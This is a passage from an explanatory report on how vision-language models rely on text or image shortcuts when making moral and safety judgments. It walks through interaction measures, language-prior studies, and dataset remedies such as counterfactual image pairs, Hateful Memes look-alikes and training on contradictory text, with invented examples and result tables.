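The conclusion also doesn't transfer directly to moral judgment. A labelled diagram is much easier to read than a photograph, and the puzzles include the exact rule to apply. In a moral case, a model has to notice the relevant details among many others and decide how much they matter. *Compose and Fuse* shows that small open models can fail to combine facts they have recognized, but not how often this explains their errors about photographs.

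The two-step procedure could help to find out. For the opened bottle of water, a researcher could ask the model to describe the scene, then to rate the action with the picture still in view. If the description leaves out the person's distress from the heat, the model probably failed to recognize it. If the model mentions the heat and the worried older adult but still condemns accepting the drink, it either failed to connect these facts with the action or gave them less weight than the annotators did. Asking it how the heat bears on the offer might distinguish the two, though its explanation could again differ from what produced the rating.

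## When a shortcut can be told apart from legitimate evidence

A researcher can change the text and the picture separately and compare the model's ratings, instead of asking the model to explain its rating. In an invented case, a man is with a small child. The text says either that he pulls her away by the arm or that he leaves her standing, and the picture shows either oncoming traffic or a playground. Suppose people rate the four combinations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) as follows.

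| | Traffic | Playground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pulls her away | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| He leaves her standing | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = average + text effect + image effect + interaction

The overall average is 3. The text effect is a row's average minus 3, so it is +0.5 for pulling and −0.5 for leaving. The image effect is zero because both columns average 3. The interaction is whatever remains. For pulling the child out of traffic, it is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0 = +1.5. It is also +1.5 for leaving her at the playground, and −1.5 for the other two combinations.

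Swapping the picture changes the rating of either action by three points, even though the picture alone does not predict the rating. A researcher who compared only the average ratings of traffic and playground scenes would conclude that the picture was irrelevant.

For the job candidate who lies in an interview, by contrast, suppose people rate the lie 1 and an honest answer 5, whether the photograph shows a friendly room or a formal one. The text effect is then ±2, and the image effect and the interaction are zero. Because human ratings can have this pattern, a large text effect in a model's ratings is not a fault in itself. A model has a text shortcut when its ratings lack an image effect or an interaction that the human ratings contain, so detecting one requires both sets of ratings.

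### What the missing combinations hide

Now suppose a dataset contains only two of the four combinations, pulling the child out of traffic (5) and leaving her at the playground (4). A text rule (pulling is 5, leaving is 4), an image rule (traffic is 5, a playground is 4) and the full table all fit it perfectly. More examples of the same two combinations would not help to choose between them, because they disagree only about the missing combinations.

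| | Pulls her away, playground | Leaves her standing, traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Text rule | 5 | 4 |
| Image rule | 4 | 5 |
| Combined rule | 2 | 1 |

Statisticians say that such a rule is not identifiable from the data. Adding one of the missing combinations rules out only some of the alternatives. If people rate pulling the child away from the playground as 2, neither the text-only rule nor the image-only rule fits, because pulling now has two ratings and so does the playground. But a rule that adds a text effect to an image effect still fits all three ratings. It scores traffic three points higher than a playground, so it predicts a rating of 7 for leaving the child in traffic. People rate that 1, so the fourth combination is needed to detect the interaction between text and image.

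Real datasets are less extreme, since a model can learn about traffic from other items, but this helps only if some of those items show the action without the scene or the scene without the action. Researchers can easily fill in the model's ratings in the table, because a model will rate any combination they give it, but they usually lack the human ratings.

Labels that record which modality mattered can't replace those ratings. Someone who approves of pulling the child out of traffic would probably report relying on both text and image. That label doesn't show whether the same person would have given the playground version a 2 or a 4, and it is consistent with both an additive rule and an interaction. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) defines synergy, a close relative of interaction, by how much a prediction changes when both modalities are available instead of one. An annotator who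 sees both at once has to imagine seeing the text alone and the image alone.

People can judge what each modality contributes more reliably on some material than on others. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed annotators both modalities and the correct answer, and asked them to rate from 0 to 5 how far the modalities overlapped, contributed separately or worked only in combination. Agreement was good overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.7, but alpha was slightly below zero on humour and sarcasm when annotators judged how much came from the language alone and how much from combining it with the video. Moral wording may cause the same difficulty, since "pulls her away" sounds rough or protective depending on what the reader has just seen. Annotators' labels can still help researchers decide which items most need a second picture.

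A unimodal baseline can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a multimodal model uses it. In the two-combination dataset, a text-only model gets everything right, but a model trained on both inputs might still have learned the image rule. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call comparisons between models "rather indirect evidence" because differences in score are often small and may reflect tuning, chance variation between training runs or the number of models compared. A survey by Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, adds that a model with a visual component can beat a text-only one even when the visual input is irrelevant, because it has more parameters.

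Making each modality uninformative on its own is sensible for a test, because no shortcut can then succeed, but applying the same rule to a model's judgments discards legitimate evidence. Removing the text effect from the traffic example changes the ratings only slightly, from 5, 2, 1 and 4 to 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. In the interview example, all four ratings become 3, so lying is rated the same as telling the truth. Counterfactual pairs in the training data and penalties in the loss function can both cause this problem if they push the text effect toward zero everywhere.

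### Removing the interaction from a trained model

Hessel and Lee devised a way to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on interactions. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), starts by running the model on every text paired with every image in a test set, including pairs that never occurred together. It then replaces the model's score for a text *t* and an image *v* with

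f̂(*t*, *v*) = (average score of *t* over all images) + (average score of *v* over all texts) − (overall average)

This projection is the closest additive approximation to the model's scores by squared error. If a model had learned the traffic table perfectly, the projection would give 3.5 for pulling and 2.5 for leaving, whatever the picture. With 3 as the dividing line between right and wrong, the projection would get two of the four verdicts correct. The drop from four correct verdicts to two shows how much the model gained from combining its inputs.

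To check that the method detects real interactions between text and image, they applied it to LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model, on two question-answering datasets built to require both inputs. Removing the interactions lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the separate effects of text and image also contributed to the model's accuracy.

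They then tested models on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as classifying the sentiment of a tweet or the purpose of an Instagram post. On six of them, removing the interactions barely reduced performance. In one Twitter task, the best model capable of using interactions between text and images scored 80.9%, and its additive projection, which removes those interactions, scored 80.7%. A simple additive model scored 76.1%, so nearly all of the best model's advantage over it must have come from making better use of each modality separately.

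EMAP thus tests a trained model directly, unlike a unimodal baseline. But it can fail to detect that a model combines text and image, which matters for moral judgments. In the earlier table of fresh and spoiled food, only serving the spoiled food is harmful. If a model scores that case 1 and the others 0, the additive projection scores it 0.75, two of the harmless cases 0.25, and the third −0.25. A threshold of 0.5 still classifies all four correctly, so the projection loses no accuracy even though the harm depends on both the request and the picture.

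Hessel and Lee found that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible patterns of verdicts that depend on one yes-or-no feature of the text and one of the image. The two exceptions are the pattern in the traffic example and its reverse. In both, changing the picture makes a right action wrong and a wrong action right. The groups of four that Zhang and colleagues built from safety scenes follow the food pattern, so a model could still pass by adding a score for how alarming the scene is to a score for how alarming the request is. Such a model would make mistakes when the scene's score was high enough to cross the threshold for refusal by itself. For example, it would refuse to describe a dish because the dish was especially rotten.

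Pairing the text of each of the roughly 1,289 text-centric items in MORALISE with every item's photograph would take about 1.7 million runs. Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated random samples of about 500 items, which need 250,000 runs each. But many of the pairs would still make no sense, such as the text about a job interview with a photograph of a dog in a hot car, and the averages would include the model's reactions to them. Crossing a few related actions with a few related scenes, as in the traffic example, avoids this but requires new data.

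### Measuring the evidence in bits

Information decomposition takes a different approach. It measures in bits how much the text *T* and the image *V* together reveal about the answer *Y*, and divides the total into four parts:

I(*T*, *V*; *Y*) = R + U_T + U_V + S

R is redundant information, which either modality supplies. U_T and U_V are the information unique to the text and to the image. S is synergy, the information available only from the two together. Liang and colleagues isolate S by considering every hypothetical dataset in which each modality alone relates to the answer exactly as in the real data, but texts and images may be paired differently. Synergy is the information about the answer in the real data minus the smallest amount in any of these datasets.

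The table applies this definition to the earlier examples, treating the listed combinations as equally common. The food and traffic values match those Liang and colleagues give for the same logical patterns.

| Data | R | U_T | U_V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traffic combinations, ratings 5 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four traffic combinations, right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four food combinations, harmful or harmless | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

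In the first row, the text and the image are interchangeable, so the data can't show which one a model uses. The last row shows how the decomposition differs from EMAP. The decomposition finds half a bit of synergy in the food example, but EMAP's additive projection loses no accuracy there. This is because EMAP tests whether verdicts get worse without the interaction, while the decomposition measures how much the two inputs reveal jointly beyond what they reveal separately.

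The decomposition also explains why two common tests of an image's importance can disagree. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) states that an image alone provides R + U_V, while adding the image to a known text provides U_V + S. An image-only baseline reflects the first sum, and removing the image from a complete input comes closer to the second. For the four traffic verdicts, the image provides zero bits on its own and one bit when the text is already known.

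For real images and texts, these quantities have to be estimated, and the estimates are rough. Liang and colleagues generated one artificial dataset with 0.56 bits of synergy, in which the answers depended entirely on combining two inputs. Their two methods gave estimates of 0.14 and 0.15 bits, along with some redundancy that was not there. Both methods correctly identified synergy as the dominant kind of information but underestimated its amount. The decomposition also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Describing the same points by distance and angle instead of horizontal and vertical position gave a very different decomposition.

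Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to 26 open models' answers on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They imitated a missing modality by replacing its internal vectors with random noise of a similar scale. Redundancy and unique visual information were small throughout, so most of the variation lay in synergy and unique language information. On two general visual benchmarks, models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlations of about 0.75) and lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. The link was weaker on a medical benchmark and on one about relations between objects.

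The InternVL and Qwen families relied more on synergy, and Gemma 3 relied more on language. Yet the largest Gemma 3 model scored 87% on the image-centric half of MORALISE, one of the better results. These findings are compatible because the image-centric items contain no written scenario that could compete with the photograph. A model's general reliance on language may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles a particular kind of moral item.

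Xiu and colleagues calculate synergy from the model's answers without comparing them to the correct answers. A model that approved of leaving the child in traffic and of dragging her away from the playground would also have one bit of synergy, although every verdict would be wrong, so increasing synergy is not a sufficient goal for training. *GeoPID* (2026) applies the decomposition to a model's internal representations and uses it to choose which visual components to amplify. Amplifying them will improve a moral verdict only if they are relevant to the case.

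### Language priors

Training may produce a shortcut even when the data could expose it. The most familiar explanation is the language prior. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) studies this with a fill-in-the-blank task. One caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer while men play volleyball. A model that follows its language prior answers "volleyball".

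They used two predictors of whether a model would get the word right. The first, the linguistic prior, compares the probabilities that the model assigns without the image:

prior = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

The second, cross-modal coverage, is the share of relevant visual details that the text already mentions, as judged by human annotators. A logistic regression on 2,839 items gave the following coefficients, where a positive value means the model was more likely to be right.

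| Model | Coverage | Linguistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.41 | −1.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.21 | −1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.08 (not significant) | −1.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.17 | −3.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.08 | −3.71 |

A stronger prior was associated with more errors in all five models, and greater coverage with fewer errors in four. The first result follows partly from how the prior's score is defined. The score is 0.5 when the text-only answer is correct, because the two probabilities are then the same, and it rises above 0.5 only when the model prefers a wrong word. So it measures how badly the words mislead the model as well as how confident the model is, and misleading words would be expected to cause errors.

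To see where the errors arise, Fang and colleagues asked simple questions about each scene: whether soccer is being played, whether the women are playing it, and whether the women are playing volleyball. They compared cases in which the image corrected a wrong text-only answer with cases in which the model kept it. Accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points on each of the first two kinds of question and by 34 on the third. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong answer, it was right only 16% of the time on the third kind, so it often agreed both that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball. A tendency to say "yes" could explain some of this, since "yes" is correct for the first two kinds of question and "no" for the third.

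The paper emphasizes cases in which a model answers all these questions correctly but the prior overrides what it has recognized, though its results suggest that such cases are uncommon. When a model answered every question about an item correctly, it also completed the caption correctly about 90% of the time or more, even with a very strong prior. Weaker priors raised accuracy by only 2 to 8 points, and several of these comparisons use fewer than 70 items. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to occur earlier, when the model fails to reject a plausible but false description of the scene.

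Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing the description of the picture, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", and some of the answers changed. Because they selected these rewordings, they present them as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They also point out that the prior is a main source of a model's knowledge. Suppressing the prior may remove the knowledge that a lie is usually wrong along with the expectation that beach games are volleyball.

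### How training can leave a modality behind

Training data can reinforce these priors. Sim and colleagues list datasets in which the text largely reveals the answer, and report that one model asked to count objects answered "two" 51% of the time. They also blame vague supervision. A caption for a whole image doesn't specify which region each phrase refers to, and a model trained on 4 million images with that information outperformed one trained on 129 million without it. Alignment data that is mostly text could similarly affect moral judgments by rewarding a model for verdicts it can reach from wording alone.

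Xiu and colleagues reproduced the training of LLaVA-1.5 to track how the balance between the two inputs changed. Synergy and unique language information both stayed low while only the connector was being trained, then rose once the language model began training on questions about images. Synergy rose more in the model with 7 billion parameters, and unique language information rose more in the one with 13 billion. The same stage taught the models both to combine their inputs and to rely on language, so a developer who measured only one of these effects would get a misleading picture of the training.

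A third explanation concerns the order in which a network learns. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analysed a simple network in which one encoder processes each modality and the network adds their outputs. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the same error. Early on, the strength Γ with which an encoder detects a useful feature grows roughly as

Γ(next step) ≈ Γ + η·A·Γ^(q−1), with q at least 3

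where η is the size of each training step and A is roughly constant. Growth depends on at least the square of the current strength, so a small lead widens quickly. If two features start at 0.10 and 0.08 and each grows at a rate equal to its own square, the second has reached only about 0.29 by the time the first reaches 1. The first then begins to eliminate the training errors. Since the gradient, the signal that tells the network how to change, shrinks with the error, the second encoder has little left to learn from.

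This fits the dataset with only two traffic combinations. Once a network learned to distinguish pulling from leaving, it would make no more errors there, so training would not push it to learn about traffic. Huang and colleagues proved that a network can fail to learn from either modality, even one with a much stronger signal, because the outcome also depends on the random starting weights. In an experiment on classifying products from text and images, an image encoder trained jointly with text scored zero on some categories that an image-only network could partly recognize.

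Their proof covers networks trained from scratch, and they explicitly exclude pretrained systems. In a VLM, the language model starts with a large advantage that isn't due to chance, so it is plausible that text usually wins, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The network they analysed is also additive, so it could never fit all four traffic verdicts, whether or not it learned to use the picture. Modality competition may therefore explain why a model ignores an image, but it can't explain why a model that uses both inputs fails to combine them.

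All of these accounts allow for cases in which text does not dominate. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) gave models images and texts that contradicted each other on mathematics, science and visual descriptions. Models favoured the text on simpler questions and shifted toward the image as the questions became more complex. The share of answers that followed the image minus the share that followed the text ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the model. A fixed correction toward the image would therefore help where models favour the text but worsen the bias where they already favour the image. The effects of the three remedies they tried, including one that analysed each modality separately before combining the results, also varied widely.

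### The explanations and moral content

The studies behind these explanations tested models on captions, products, general and medical questions, mathematics and science, not on moral judgments. Research on moral content offers only indirect evidence for the explanations. The language prior would explain why models overlook a photograph that changes the meaning of an action, but not why GPT-4o named violations in MORALISE more accurately without the photographs. Testing the effect of text-heavy alignment data would require comparing models trained on different mixtures of data, which Yang and colleagues did not do. Testing modality competition would require similar training experiments with moral items.

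The language prior is the easiest of the three to test. For the child in the traffic example, a researcher could measure how likely the model is to call the man's action wrong from the text alone, then show it the picture and ask whether there is oncoming traffic, and then ask for a verdict with the picture in view. If the model's errors matched its text-only answer even when it had correctly identified the traffic, the prior would be a good explanation. The researcher would also need to test the playground version, because a model that judged the action acceptable in traffic might do so no matter what the man was pulling the child away from.

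## Reducing shortcuts by changing the training data

If a rule that uses only the text or only the image fits the training data, training does little to replace it. The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the rule fails. Researchers first tried this on factual questions about pictures, and then on detecting hateful memes, which is closer to moral judgment.

### One question, two pictures

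In the original dataset for visual question answering (VQA), people wrote questions while looking at a picture, which made many answers easy to guess. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. *Yin and Yang* (2015) collected two similar clipart scenes for each yes-or-no question, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". On these pairs, a model given only the question did no better than chance.

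Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, extended the idea to photographs. For each question about a photograph, they showed an online worker the question, its answer and the 24 most similar photographs. The worker looked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became its label. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs.

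For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph. Some answers hardly ever vary, such as the colour of a banana. About 9% of the new photographs had the same answer as the original, because the worker made a mistake or people disagreed.

Goyal and colleagues stress that balancing the answers over a whole dataset is not enough, because the answer has to vary for the same question. This applies to moral data too: about half the items in MORALISE show no violation, but if every item with the word "steals" showed a violation, a model could still judge those items from that word alone.

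The table shows accuracy on the balanced test questions after training on different data. MCB was the winning model in a 2016 VQA competition.

| Model | Original training data | Balanced, same size | Balanced, about twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| MCB | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Balancing the training data without changing its size improved MCB by 1.9 points. Doubling the data added another 3.1 points, more than half of the total gain. MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12.8 to 16.1 points, which suggests that MCB used the pictures somewhat more. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than current VLMs.

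### Memes with harmless look-alikes

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to hate speech in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. They defined hate speech as an attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, but illustrated the idea with a meme that is mean but not hateful. The caption "love the way you smell today" is insulting over a picture of a skunk but harmless over a picture of roses. The skunk picture is also harmless with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell".

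Annotators rebuilt real memes with licensed stock photographs, and others rated how hateful they were. For each hateful meme, annotators then looked for the smallest change to the picture or the caption that would make it harmless. If both kinds of change worked, the meme counted as multimodal hate. If only one worked, the hate was probably in a single modality, almost always the text, though the annotators might have failed to find a suitable picture.

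The full dataset has 10,000 memes. In its test set, 40% of the items are multimodal hate, 10% are hateful in one modality alone, 20% are look-alikes with a new picture, 20% are look-alikes with a new caption, and 10% are other harmless memes. The items that are hateful in one modality matter because a model should still recognize hate that is clear from the words alone.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
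| People | 84.7% |
| Picture-only model | 52.7% |
| Text-only model | 62.8% |
| Average of a text and a picture model | 63.2% |
| Best combined model | 69.5% |

The proportions leave more room for shortcuts than Kiela and colleagues suggest when they say that a system has to be multimodal to solve this task. A rule that labeled as hateful every item whose caption appears in a hateful meme would fail only on the 20% of items that put such a caption on a harmless picture, so it could score about 80%. No text-only model could learn this rule perfectly for new captions, but the example shows that look-alikes fully block a shortcut only if there are as many of each kind as there are hateful memes.

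The look-alikes also introduced a new pattern. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), annotators had made most of the hateful memes harmless just by describing the picture in the caption. A model could therefore learn that a literal caption means a harmless meme, a rule that uses both the text and the picture but requires no understanding of hate.

For the associated competition, the organizers added harmless look-alikes that VisualBERT had misclassified. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports 140 of them in one validation set. Such items make a test harder for VisualBERT, but other models may use different shortcuts.

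### Shortcuts that survived

Classifiers trained on these look-alikes still relied on text. Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, trained classifiers on three meme datasets, including Hateful Memes. They estimated how much each word and each patch of the picture contributed to a prediction, and found that the text accounted for 83% of the contribution on average.

They also took 100 hateful memes about well-known people and made two harmless versions of each. In one they replaced the person pictured, for example Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler, and in the other a program rewrote the caption. They scored the classifiers with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The classifier trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.75 on the set with new captions but only 0.43 on the set with new pictures. It may have made no use of the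 pictures, or its image encoder, an older object-recognition network, may have been unable to tell the two people apart.

Newer models have made limited progress on Hateful Memes. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.8% accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fine-tuned (trained further) on the dataset, and 74.2% for GPT-5 mini without fine-tuning. Both models score about ten percentage points below people.

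Bhaskar and colleagues built a new test from 500 meme templates, each with ten versions that refer to different groups. The templates cover 25 rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm, disguised slurs and replies that oppose hate. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, of 74.1 on Hateful Memes but 45.5 on the new test. The researchers attribute the gap to shortcuts specific to the original dataset.

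But the same model without fine-tuning also scored only 46.0 on the new test, so training on Hateful Memes can't have caused most of the failure. Some of the low scores probably reflect a bias toward one answer. Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so a model that always answered "hateful" would get 66.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 40. Pixtral, another open model, came close, with 65.4% and 41.5.

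To repair the failure without changing the model's weights, the researchers trained a vector to add to its internal state at each layer. Using 500 memes from 50 templates, they trained the vectors to produce the right labels and to reproduce the answers the model gave when shown 32 labelled examples. Qwen3-VL's score on the other 450 templates rose from 46.0 to 72.8, and its score on Hateful Memes did not fall. Showing it the 32 examples without training the vectors had raised the score only to 48.7, so most of the gain must have come from training on the labels. Another model, InternVL3.5, improved only from 46.8 to 52.5.

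The 500 training memes and the test memes came from the same four researchers, so the vectors may partly capture how this group writes and labels memes. One text shortcut also persisted, as models often condemned memes that argue against hate, apparently because hostile words appeared near the name of a group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also lists over-sensitivity to keywords among the errors VLMs make on memes.

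### Training on text that contradicts the picture

Another approach adds misleading text to the training data and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, first measured how misleading text affects ten VLMs. For each picture and question, they asked GPT-4o to write two passages with similar sentence structure, a matching one that supported the right answer and a corrupted one that supported a wrong answer. They took a third, irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the VLMs that the text might contain errors.

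To calculate how often a model preferred the text, they used the cases where its answer from the passage alone differed from its answer from the picture alone:

text preference = share following the text / (share following the text + share following the picture)

The table gives results for questions from VQA v2.

| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference |
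|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion parameters) | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o had similar text preferences, but Qwen2-VL lost far more accuracy. The text preference measure leaves out answers that match neither the text nor the picture, so a model with a low value can still lose accuracy because of the text.

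Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned the two open models in the table on only 1,000 examples. They divided the examples equally among text-only questions, ordinary questions about pictures, and questions about pictures with a matching, corrupted or irrelevant passage.

| Added passage | LLaVA-NeXT before | After | Qwen2-VL before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
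| Matching | 92.3% | 87.6% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| Corrupted | 28.7% | 71.3% | 50.8% | 82.7% |
| Irrelevant | 79.4% | 77.3% | 83.7% | 84.0% |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the damage from corrupted text, whereas telling LLaVA-NeXT to focus on the image raised its accuracy with corrupted text only to 34.3%. But after fine-tuning, both models also made less use of true text. The improvement from adding a matching passage, compared with no passage, fell from 7.3 points to 2.8 for Qwen2-VL and from 12.9 to 10.1 for LLaVA-NeXT. Some loss may be unavoidable, since a model that can't distinguish false passages from true ones can't rely less on the false ones without relying less on them all.

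The improvement carried over to some other tasks. When LLaVA-NeXT had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code, where attackers can insert a false brand name, its average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 46.4% to 72.3%. It had therefore not just learned to recognize GPT-4o's false passages. On mathematical problems, its average barely changed (41.0% to 41.6%).

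Without the text-only questions, the fine-tuned model tended to reject text indiscriminately. This suggests that removing text-only data can do harm, which complicates the researchers' theoretical argument that VLMs favor text because their training includes much more text-only data than multimodal data. The argument also gives only an upper bound on the model's error, which doesn't establish that the imbalance causes the preference.

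In this training, the picture was always right when it conflicted with the text. Moral items are different, because a true sentence can leave out something important. The picture of the person suffering from the heat adds to the text about the opened bottle without contradicting it. In the interview item, the text should determine the verdict, because a friendly room doesn't make the candidate's lie acceptable. A model that learned to follow the picture whenever the two suggested different verdicts would get that item wrong, so moral training data would need to include conflicts where the text should determine the verdict.

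### Changing the text and vision parts separately

If a shortcut came mainly from one part of a model, researchers might be able to correct that part and leave the rest alone. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tried this with gender bias in CLIP and PaliGemma 2. CLIP uses separate text and image encoders to score how well a caption fits a picture. PaliGemma 2 is a VLM that feeds image vectors into a language model. They changed the text part, the vision part or both, and froze the rest, leaving its weights unchanged.

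Their first method was *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds training examples that contradict a stereotype. They used captioned portraits of celebrities whose features, such as beards, smiles or age, went against gender stereotypes. They selected existing portraits instead of editing them, so the portraits did not form counterfactual pairs in the sense used for moral items.

The second method, which they applied to CLIP, used a *task vector*, the change in a model's weights after it learns a task:

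ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

They fine-tuned CLIP on stereotypical portraits and then subtracted part of the change from the original weights:

W(debiased) = W(original) − (1 − *b*)·α·ΔW

With their settings of α = 0.56 and *b* = 0.78, this removes about 12% of ΔW. Moving the weights away from what the model learns from the stereotypical data is meant to weaken the stereotype.

They tested how accurately the models identify people's gender in pictures of occupational settings. The gender gap is the difference between the models' accuracy for men and for women. The table gives results for pictures that show only one person.

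| Model | Method | Part changed | Average accuracy | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | none | none | 63% | 33 |
| PaliGemma 2 | counterfactual data | text | 99% | 1 |
| PaliGemma 2 | counterfactual data | vision | 40% | 3 |
| PaliGemma 2 | counterfactual data | both | 97% | 1 |
| CLIP | none | none | 94% | 6 |
| CLIP | counterfactual data | text | 94% | 5 |
| CLIP | counterfactual data | vision | 97% | 0 |
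| CLIP | task vector | text | 46% | 57 |
| CLIP | task vector | vision | 43% | 39 |
| CLIP | task vector | both | 17% | 19 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the bias lies more in CLIP's vision encoder and in PaliGemma 2's text part. But changing PaliGemma 2's vision part closed the gap almost as well, while making the model wrong about most people of both genders. The task vectors made CLIP much less accurate and widened its gap. On pictures of two people, however, applying one to the text encoder reduced the gap from 30 points to 8, but accuracy fell from 56% to 6%. A smaller gap is therefore evidence of success only if accuracy holds up. Similarly, a model that gave every action a moral rating of 3 would have no modality shortcut, but only because it wasn't judging the actions at all.

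The training captions contained words such as "he" and "she", so PaliGemma 2 may have achieved its best result just by becoming better at identifying gender. Higher accuracy would shrink the gap even if the underlying associations remained, because the gap can't exceed two points when average accuracy is 99%.

The study shows that researchers can train the parts separately and get different results, but it does not show that a text shortcut is located in the language model. The language model in a VLM processes the image vectors as well as the words, so retraining it can change how it uses the picture. It is also the larger part of PaliGemma 2, with 2.5 billion parameters compared with 0.5 billion for vision, so training has more to adjust. Locating a shortcut in one part is harder still when a moral judgment combines an action with a scene. The vision encoder doesn't receive the action,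 so changing it could help the model recognize a moving car but not judge how the car affects whether reading is acceptable.

### What a moral version needs

Safety researchers have already built some of the training data needed. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) includes 10,115 pairs in which the same request appears with two different images and has a different safety label with each. As with the pairs in MSSBench, a model can't get both cases right from the text alone, but it could from the image alone, for example by objecting to every dangerous-looking scene.

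A moral dataset would need to vary both the action and the picture, and keep the items where the text or the image alone is enough to justify the judgment. An invented example with two pictures of the same two friends shows how this could work.

| Action | On a sofa | In a moving car, with the person acting at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a book | acceptable | wrong |
| Refusing to look at a friend who is talking | wrong | acceptable |
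| Listening to quiet music | acceptable | acceptable |
| Mocking the friend's illness | wrong | wrong |

In each of the first two rows, changing the picture reverses the verdict, but in opposite directions. A rule that uses only the text or only the image can't get all four cases right, and neither can one that adds their separate effects. In the last two rows, the text determines the verdict. Without these rows, the text alone would never predict the verdict, and training could teach the model to give it no weight of its own. The full dataset would also need pictures that determine the verdict by themselves, such as a man kicking a dog, paired with questions that don't describe the act.

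A text-only rule could still get six of the eight cases right. An overall score would hide this shortcut, so researchers would need to report the two halves of the table separately. A successful method would raise the score on the first two rows without lowering it on the last two. Deng and colleagues made a similar check when they tested whether resistance to false text reduced the use of true text.

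Researchers could adapt the procedure that Han and colleagues used for NormLens. ChatGPT started from the description of a real picture in which the action would be acceptable, but people judged the action only with a photograph of a new context, where it was meant to be wrong. If people also judged it with the original picture, each action judged as intended with both pictures would provide two examples with the same action and opposite judgments.

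However, people unanimously called the action wrong in only 187 of about 2,200 situations (8.5%). At that rate, researchers would need five people to judge each of nearly 12,000 situations to get 1,000 clear cases of wrongdoing. They would then lose some pairs because people disagreed about the original picture. Actions that no picture can excuse would still be useful, since they belong in the text-settled part of the dataset.

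### Disagreement, side effects and artefacts

Annotators need to agree on every item in a group, which is much harder than agreeing on one. In Hateful Memes, people matched the official label 84.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would match all four labels in a group about 51% of the time. For the outside volunteers in MORALISE, who matched 94.1% of the labels, the figure would be 78%. Keeping only unanimous groups would make the labels more reliable but leave mostly easy cases. Researchers could instead collect ratings and train the model to reproduce the difference between the ratings of two pictures, without reducing each rating to "right" or "wrong".

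It is also hard to change only one thing in a picture. Replacing Anne Frank with Hitler changes the person's age and gender as well as their identity. Moving someone from a sofa to a car changes their posture and surroundings. Image editing gives more control than searching for similar photographs. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses it to isolate the feature that makes an image unsafe, and none of the models it tested without further training scored above 76%. An edit that looks small can still have side effects, so a useful control would be to make equally large edits that should not affect the verdict, such as changing the colour of the car, and check that the verdict stays the same.

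Generated pairs can also create new shortcuts. If all the acceptable scenes were original photographs and all the wrong ones were edited, a model could learn to detect editing. Editing both versions would help. Kiela and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt every meme with the same tool. Repeated content can also create shortcuts. ChatGPT suggested funerals and hospitals so often for NormLens that Han and colleagues limited how many examples could include them. Without that limit, a model might have learned to judge almost any action at a funeral as wrong.

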